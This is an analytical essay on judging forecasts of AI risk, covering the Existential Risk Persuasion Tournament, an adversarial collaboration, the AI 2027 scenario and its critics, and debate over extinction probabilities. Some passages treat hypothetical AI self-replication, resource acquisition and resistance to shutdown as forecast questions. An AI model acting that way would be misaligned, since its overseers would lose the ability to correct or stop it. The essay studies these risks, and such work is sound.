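| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Goldman's ratio, from the first section, gives a rough estimate of how much these results should shift an adviser's trust towards the experts. An outcome to which experts gave 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did is 2.5 times as likely if the experts' picture of AI progress is right. Seeing that outcome should move an adviser from even odds to about 71% in favour of that picture. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which would move the adviser to more than 98%, but this calculation requires the outcomes to be independent. All four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so the lower figure is probably closer.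 The ratio also only compares two groups that were both too pessimistic about AI progress. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes about a 25% chance.

Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air in a year was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the result was 0.01 million. The climate specialists and the AI specialists were presumably different people. Even so, part of the experts' advantage on AI may come from a general tendency of specialists to expect quick progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate for language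 models but less accurate for hydrogen.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about improbable events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but they did not beat the trend. An adviser can extend a trend without technical training, so this is a useful first check on any specialist's short-term forecast, and a specialist who departs from the trend ought to be able to explain why. The check is less useful for events with no earlier series of results, such as a first gold medal.

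These results do not show which group is right about extinction. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Goldman thought a track record was possibly the best evidence a novice could have about an expert, but the track records here cover only three years, while the disputed forecast covers 78 years.

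The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Using one philosopher's opinion as the test shows how hard it is to write a question about AGI with a clear answer.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

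Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had never engaged properly. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

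The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and three question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the organisers asked both to summarise the other's view. By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall was due to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

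The two sides understood each other reasonably well. In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that the risk might be low because killing every human being is very hard, and that it might be high because nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what people want. But the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted the argument that survival would itself require many things to go right, and the concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case omitted the argument that 2100 is too early for AI to be that dangerous. Still, the exercise resembles a mild version of the language test that Collins and Evans propose for interactional expertise. The sceptics nearly passed it for the arguments about risk, though nobody tested them on machine learning.

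Participants also searched for what the project called cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Together with the organisers they produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers selected the most promising for forecasts. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the ultimate risk if it happened. Call the catastrophe U and the event C. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to be the average of the estimates they might hold later:

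P(U) = P(C) × P(U, if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U, if C doesn't happen).

This limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1% today and sees a chance *q* of later raising that estimate to 1% or more. The average of the possible later estimates is then at least *q* × 1%. Since that average must equal 0.1%, *q* can be at most 10%. A sceptic who thought the chance was higher than 10% would already have good reason to raise today's estimate.

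One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%, ten times the original estimate. If it didn't, the median concerned estimate would still be about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

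Low starting estimates are only part of the explanation. Most of the time before 2100 comes after 2030, so an answer by then provides only limited evidence about the whole period. Participants may also have missed a better question, or imagined different events when they read the same words. When asked whether an AI would resist being shut down, a worried participant might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a minor malfunction that technically counts.

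Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. For example, the median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that the government would require tests of AI models before release by 2030, and the median sceptic thought it 10% likely, but the answer would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether respected alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants expect trusted peers to change their minds only on learning something new. That expectation is sensible as long as somebody in the group is examining the evidence independently. If everyone is waiting for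 everyone else, the group's agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had new experiments to argue over, while the 22 forecasters had mainly each other's reasoning and the news.

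### What the two sides disagree about

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed less than their forecasts of 0.12% and 20% suggest. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

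They also disagreed about how likely AI systems are to develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only some of the gap, since the medians were still 1% and 32% on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

Public arguments about AI follow a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers, and to label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about the same risk to find incompatible premises. Disagreements about existential risk and jobs came mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs, while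 values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

The method has limitations. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models had to infer, though two human coders checked a sample of 30 speakers. Podcast guests may also explain themselves differently from scientists writing for one another. But Koçak and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as the adversarial collaboration from very different material, which makes that conclusion more credible.

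If they are right, the dispute over extinction belongs mostly to risk assessment, and an adviser can't dismiss it as a clash of values. Advocates in Kantrowitz's science court, which might otherwise suit such a dispute, would have had little evidence to put before the judges, because the disputed claims concern systems that don't exist yet. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A legislator who agrees doesn't need to know which group is right, though people also dispute whether estimates like these should inform policy at all.

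### Whether generalists deserve weight on AI

Some people in the AI safety community would give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight. They argue that a track record justifies deference only in the field where it was earned, and that superforecasters' record on AI is poor. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines. In one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Critics also complain that many superforecasters know little about AI and rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The base rate for extinction depends on what one compares AI with. New technologies have never caused human extinction, which suggests a low rate. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration started instead from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans,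 which has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If that is the better comparison, long practice with base rates doesn't help forecasters who compare AI with earlier technologies.

Defenders of the generalists reply that whether AI will cause extinction depends only partly on AI itself. It also depends on wars, weapons, regulation and how quickly companies adopt new technology, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. A researcher who builds language models may have no special knowledge of whether a machine could defeat an army. Collins and Evans make the same point about scientists speaking outside their specialism, and it seems right. It weakens the case for deferring to AI researchers, though it does not show that superforecasters know the answer.

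A related argument is that people who have built careers on preventing an AI catastrophe may be biased, because they have a lot to lose if the risk turns out to be small. In a discussion following the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration, one commenter argued that superforecasters have much less at stake, so their failure to move even to 1% or 2% is a strong sign that the case for alarm isn't good enough. The commenter also said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another commenter partly answered this by arguing that sceptics can point to the fact that such a catastrophe has never happened, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would come about, which naturally takes more steps. This explains why the concerned side's arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

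Not all successful generalist forecasters agree with the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that several forecasters whom the writer Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his forecasting contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that friendships and shared communities could explain the pattern. The pattern still suggests that general forecasting skill doesn't by itself produce scepticism about AI risk.

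The experts have a clearly better record than the superforecasters on short-term forecasts of AI capabilities. An adviser should give the experts more weight on those questions, while remembering that they were surprised too. The tournament's evidence does not justify deferring to either group on extinction by 2100. An adviser could do better by splitting that question. For instance, AI researchers could estimate when a model might be able to plan an attack on a power grid, and engineers and security specialists could estimate how much damage the attack would do. Superforecasters may still be useful for estimating how governments would respond, which is closer to the kind of question that earned them their reputation.

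## AI 2027: a capability forecast and its technical critics

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems learn to do the coding for AI research early in 2027. Within about a year they become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had defended their numbers with written arguments. The AI Futures Project also released a simulation and its code, so outsiders could check how the dates followed from the data. A physicist who writes as titotal checked them and found several errors, which the group acknowledged. titotal also objected to one assumption that the group still defends.

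### The authors and their audience

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) lists its authors' backgrounds, which mix technical and policy work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. He worked on the company's governance team and wrote internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold, according to a column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland had researched AI robustness and ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. Thomas Larsen had done safety research before founding the Center for AI Policy, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, advises US policymakers of both parties. Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the story to make it more engaging.

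According to the AI 2027 team, in the first few weeks almost a million people visited the scenario's website, and team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group (quoted in titotal, 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*).

In a footnote to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario shows roughly their mode, the single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still expect AGI to arrive after it. Some readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction.

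### From task lengths to dates

The main data came from METR, the testing organisation whose future findings had served as a crux for the tournament's sceptics. Lifland described its method in an interview with Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode whose host worked at METR when he recorded it. METR collects software tasks and times skilled people doing them, or sometimes estimates the time. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and records which ones the model completes. Models complete nearly all tasks that take a person less than a minute, and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form,

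chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*k*),

where *L* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls. Suppose *H* is one hour and *k* is 1. The model then completes half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is an hour and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes, though it may take far less time than a person on either.

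METR sets a task's length by timing only the people who complete it. If only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and takes an hour, the task counts as an hour long. As Filan points out, a model that completes 30% of such tasks would get a 50% horizon of under an hour, even though it does better than almost everybody. The people METR timed were also not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. titotal notes that the horizons would be much shorter if models were compared with experts doing familiar work.

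To turn horizons into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target and a rate of growth. The target in *AI 2027* was a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this would take an 80% horizon of ten years. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, thought six weeks would be enough. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, the wait is

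*T* × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon).

The simulation started at a task length of 15 minutes, with a central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. Jurkovic's target of six weeks of full-time work, about 250 hours, is ten doublings away, or 45 months. Lifland's target of ten years, about 20,000 hours, is a little over 16 doublings away, or 73 months. Counting from April 2025, these targets fall around the start of 2029 and in the spring of 2031. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's but falls little more than two years later.

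Neither date is in 2027. "AI 2027" reached earlier dates by assuming that AI would speed up AI research and by giving substantial weight to the idea that doublings would get shorter even without that help.

### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Lifland put a 45% probability on what he calls superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The authors now measure growth against the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, instead of calendar time, but the arithmetic is the same.) Take an invented first doubling of 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

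4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The table follows a horizon that starts at 15 minutes.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 80 | 35 |
| 40 | about 140 million working years | 160 | 39 |

The formula gives no sensible answer after 40 months. When titotal calculated the horizon in 2030 using the central values from *AI 2027*, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

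The 40 months depend only on the length of the first doubling and how fast the doublings shrink, so the starting horizon has little influence. Starting at about one second instead of 15 minutes, which is ten doublings lower, would delay the 256-hour horizon by 40 months if the doublings were constant. If they shrank, the delay would be nine months, and the horizon would still reach infinity in month 40. A Reddit user ran a similar test on the real simulation, cutting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

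The rate of shrinkage, by contrast, has a very large influence. In the invented example, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months if the rate is 5% per doubling, and after 27 months if it is 15%. The original simulation fixed the rate at exactly 10%, and titotal could find no explanation for that choice. Lifland had added a range of rates by June 2025.

In a long reply that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) accept the algebra but argue that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also slowing the first doublings. They think the speed of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. In the invented example, a horizon that starts ten doublings lower would then need 11.5 months for its first doubling, 75 months to climb to 15 minutes, and 115 months to reach infinity. This adjustment makes the nanosecond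 case behave sensibly, but it leaves open whether doublings get shorter in the first place.

### Errors in the code and the charts

A model of steady trends should also describe the past when run backwards, a test called backcasting. The simulation included a multiplier for how much AI tools speed up AI research, set at about 1.1 for early 2025. When titotal ran the simulation backwards, the multiplier for 2022 was around 0.6. This would mean that AI tools had slowed research by 40%, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

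Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to a bug. Lifland expected superhuman coders to make progress 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. He had intended to average only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The simulated research therefore went much too fast through the middle of the forecast. Fixing this alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. It also made the curve with shrinking doublings fit past horizons better and the curve with constant doublings fit worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the better fit partly to luck, since they had not run the test before publishing.

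The authors preferred a more complicated second model, which started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human, but the simulation used each forecaster's personal estimate instead of the result. The critic titotal found that Jurkovic's most likely date fell well outside the range from the fitted curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that forecasters should use judgement to adjust such a result. They also made the write-up clearer and dropped RE-Bench from their next model. For his part, titotal retracted his claim that the write-up omitted the personal estimates, which the authors had included in a table.

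The authors also generated the best-known chart separately from the simulation, as a simplified illustration that Lifland ran out of time to replace. It showed past horizons with a curve rising steeply through 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo both posted versions of it with new results as evidence for the forecast. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%. The authors later found that a coding error had also given the curve the wrong shape. They apologised, but pointed out that the faulty curve rose faster in 2025 than the simulation's typical path, so new results looked less favourable to them than they should have.

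Even if the code had no errors, the data would allow many different forecasts. METR's series then had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them that were almost identical over the past. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. Across six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, the forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

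The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had reported other problems earlier. In their first reply, in June, they had said the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later edited the comment to say that it might be. By December they had calculated that the corrections, most of them prompted by the two critics, together moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They also added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

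### Which objections needed machine learning

A reader could find most of these errors without knowing much about AI. titotal claims some familiarity with the field but no expertise. Summing the shrinking doublings takes school mathematics. Running the simulation backwards, or noticing that it never uses a fitted curve, takes practice with models and code. In Collins and Evans's terms, titotal had contributory expertise in building simulations, the relevant specialty for a large part of the forecast.

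Access to the code was not enough to find all its problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another reader, describes running the simulation and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. That reader still missed several of the other problems. The bugs also survived review before publication by what the authors say were hundreds of people, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. This fits Goldman's warning about counting supporters, since a reviewer who comments on the story provides almost no evidence about whether 300 lines of code are correct.

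Lifland and Kokotajlo give two arguments that doublings of AI's time horizon should get shorter. First, they argue that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite on METR's definition, and doubling at a steady rate would never reach that. Second, they argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and correcting mistakes. Those general skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should need less additional progress.

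Against this, titotal observed that language models learn from examples, and that there are many more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. In a later comment, titotal calculated that the published settings would take the horizon from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the simulation counted the help from AI researchers separately. Judging this exchange takes some knowledge of how training works and what has driven progress so far, but specialists have little direct evidence to apply that knowledge to. Lifland, for example, set the rate of shrinkage partly by asking himself how much harder various coding projects had felt.

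A commenter on the critique also pointed out that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually with tests that show whether the work is right, while much of AI research does not. A system could therefore have a year-long horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to run a research project. Someone who has done AI research is better placed than a physicist or a professional forecaster to judge how much this matters.

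Some of the dispute is about standards rather than facts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, attributes many of the disagreements to how closely a model ought to match past data, and thinks titotal sometimes asks for too much. According to titotal, a model in physics needs either strong theory or a good fit to data before anyone bases decisions on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that people have to decide anyway, and they think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Their example is someone considering law school, who is betting on when AGI will arrive whether or not they put a number on it. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't excuse publishing a simplified curve without making clear that it did not come from the model.

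### The record since

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

Results varied widely across the forecast's components. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. The effect of AI tools on research speed was also well below the forecast, mainly because the authors' starting estimate was too high. AI Futures Project explains that *AI 2027* appeared before a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

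The overall figure of 65% comes from averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. Progress on time horizons, the measure at the centre of the dispute, was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the original simulation, but 0.66 times when compared with the faulty curve from the chart.

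None of this tests the disputed assumption, because one year is too short. In the invented example, a 15-minute horizon grows in 12 months to 2 hours with constant doubling times and 2.6 hours with shrinking ones, a difference that could easily be noise. After 36 months the horizons would be 128 hours and more than 450 working years, but METR may not be able to measure horizons that long. In May 2026 it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If progress matched *AI 2027*, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which those tasks could not confirm.

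The authors have since moved their forecasts later. At the end of 2025 they released a new model of timelines and of how fast progress would be afterwards. In the interview, which Filan published in August 2026 but recorded earlier in the year, Lifland said that his own median for AGI was about 2035 and that Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to 2030. He added that strong results since their last official update might bring both dates forward somewhat, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland now gives superexponential growth, the assumption titotal attacked, a probability of about 90%, twice his original figure. He nonetheless expects AGI later because other parts of the model also changed.

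### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to bring gradual, year-on-year economic improvement, as earlier innovations did, and argue that safety concerns could keep people from using it in some areas for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that even advanced AI will spread slowly.

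If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, a long time horizon is weak evidence of when AI will transform the economy, and perfecting titotal's curves would not settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores mean less. A guide to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews.

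The two teams nevertheless wrote a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It begins by setting out how differently they see the next decade, but they still agree on a good deal of policy. Both accept that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also support transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI. For an adviser looking for policies that work whichever side is right, this list is more useful than either forecast, because people who expect very different futures have already argued over it.

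### What an analyst could have learned

An analyst with no modelling skill could have learned quite a lot by December 2025. The footnote about the mode was there from the start. The authors' concessions are easy to understand, and they are credible because they were embarrassing. An analyst can cite the fall from 55% to 30% without understanding the bug behind it. Checking whether a source supports a claim also takes no mathematics. Davies did this in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* and argued that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that contain no evidence for its predictions.

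In May 2025 the same analyst would have had much less material to work with, because the detailed critique came two months after the scenario and the full reply six months after that. An adviser with a month to write a memo could not have waited for either, and would have done better to pay a programmer to spend a week testing the simulation.

The analyst could also have asked the authors what their forecast would be without the disputed assumption. In his first reply to titotal, Lifland said that on his updated model, somebody who rejects superexponential growth but accepts the rest should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. With the assumption included, the updated models gave about 25% to 40%. If a 10% chance is enough to justify a measure, such as a reporting rule for AI developers, a legislator considering it wouldn't need to know whether doublings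 get shorter. If a measure is justified only at 30%, the decision would depend on the assumption, and the analyst would have had no good way to judge it.

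## Whether extinction probabilities should inform policy

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median forecast of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such forecasts, because they think the numbers are little more than guesses and that people trust a guess more when it is stated as a percentage. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them privately.

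### Three ways to defend a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to use a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. A car insurer can look at drivers in the same city, and although a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to find comparisons for. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI much harder to find comparisons for than political events. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these comparisons help little with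 the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, even though no one has seen one cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests then help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

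That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants gave for their forecasts and found speculation that anybody might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet to help its computers run faster. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's chart. A good track record might justify trusting someone who can't explain an estimate, but only on similar questions. Few people would believe a forecast that aliens will land within a year just because the forecaster had an excellent record on elections.

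Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and now that its medians are public, participants in a future tournament could do well by staying close to them. They also say that anyone who must use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters', since experts in a field have tended to forecast worse than trained generalists. But the experts did better on the tournament's AI questions that have since been resolved.

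### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs to give reasons for the extinction probabilities it acts on, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would burden particular companies and researchers, who could fairly ask why. An official who cited a median expert estimate of 3% could not explain where the number came from, because the experts had no method for producing it.

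For this reason they place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. In a footnote they set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because nobody is using low estimates to justify limits on freedom. This is a defensible principle about liberty, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is.

A commenter on the essay asked whether uncertainty applies equally to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. They also report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say 15% is about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a cut-off of roughly 0.015%. These examples suggest that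 it is hard to discuss AI risk without using the kind of estimate they want governments to ignore.

### Whether a track record could expose exaggeration

In the most technical part of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody could tell from a track record that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows and states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

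The number of forecasts needed to detect systematic exaggeration of small risks depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detection would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

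However, they assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, since one of them will happen to face more surprising outcomes. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out. They get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and differ only on the rest. The number of questions needed is roughly

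(1.645 × *s* / *g*)²,

where *g* is F's average advantage per question, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a question, and 1.645 is the value from the bell curve that corresponds to 95%. With the logarithmic score, *g* is 0.000025. When the questions differ, *s* is about 0.71, and the formula gives about two billion, 20 times as many as in the essay. When the questions are the same, *s* falls to about 0.005 and the answer falls to about 100,000. The table gives the results of the same calculation for both rules.

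| Questions each forecaster answers | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as estimated in the essay | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, recalculated | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

The last two rows are rough, because each result depends on only about half a dozen rare events happening. A tournament with a thousand questions about rare events would be large but feasible, and detecting gross exaggeration would take fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and 1% is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none of the 300 happened, that would be evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

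So a test could in principle detect exaggeration, and this part of the argument is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But nobody has run such a test on forecasters of AI risk, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had far too few questions for one. The recalculation also doesn't affect their objection that skill on other questions may not carry over to AI. Even the researchers who developed superforecasting expect its advantage to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

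Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry, that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high numbers. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 1%. The best number to report is the mean, 0.34%, even though the middle value is 0.01%. But a government that weighs expected losses needs the mean, so for that government, at least, reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk. If the 1% case is a real possibility, most of the expected loss comes from it.

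### How much evidence is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof is an example of an older idea in the philosophy of science. Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand far more certainty to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept when they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

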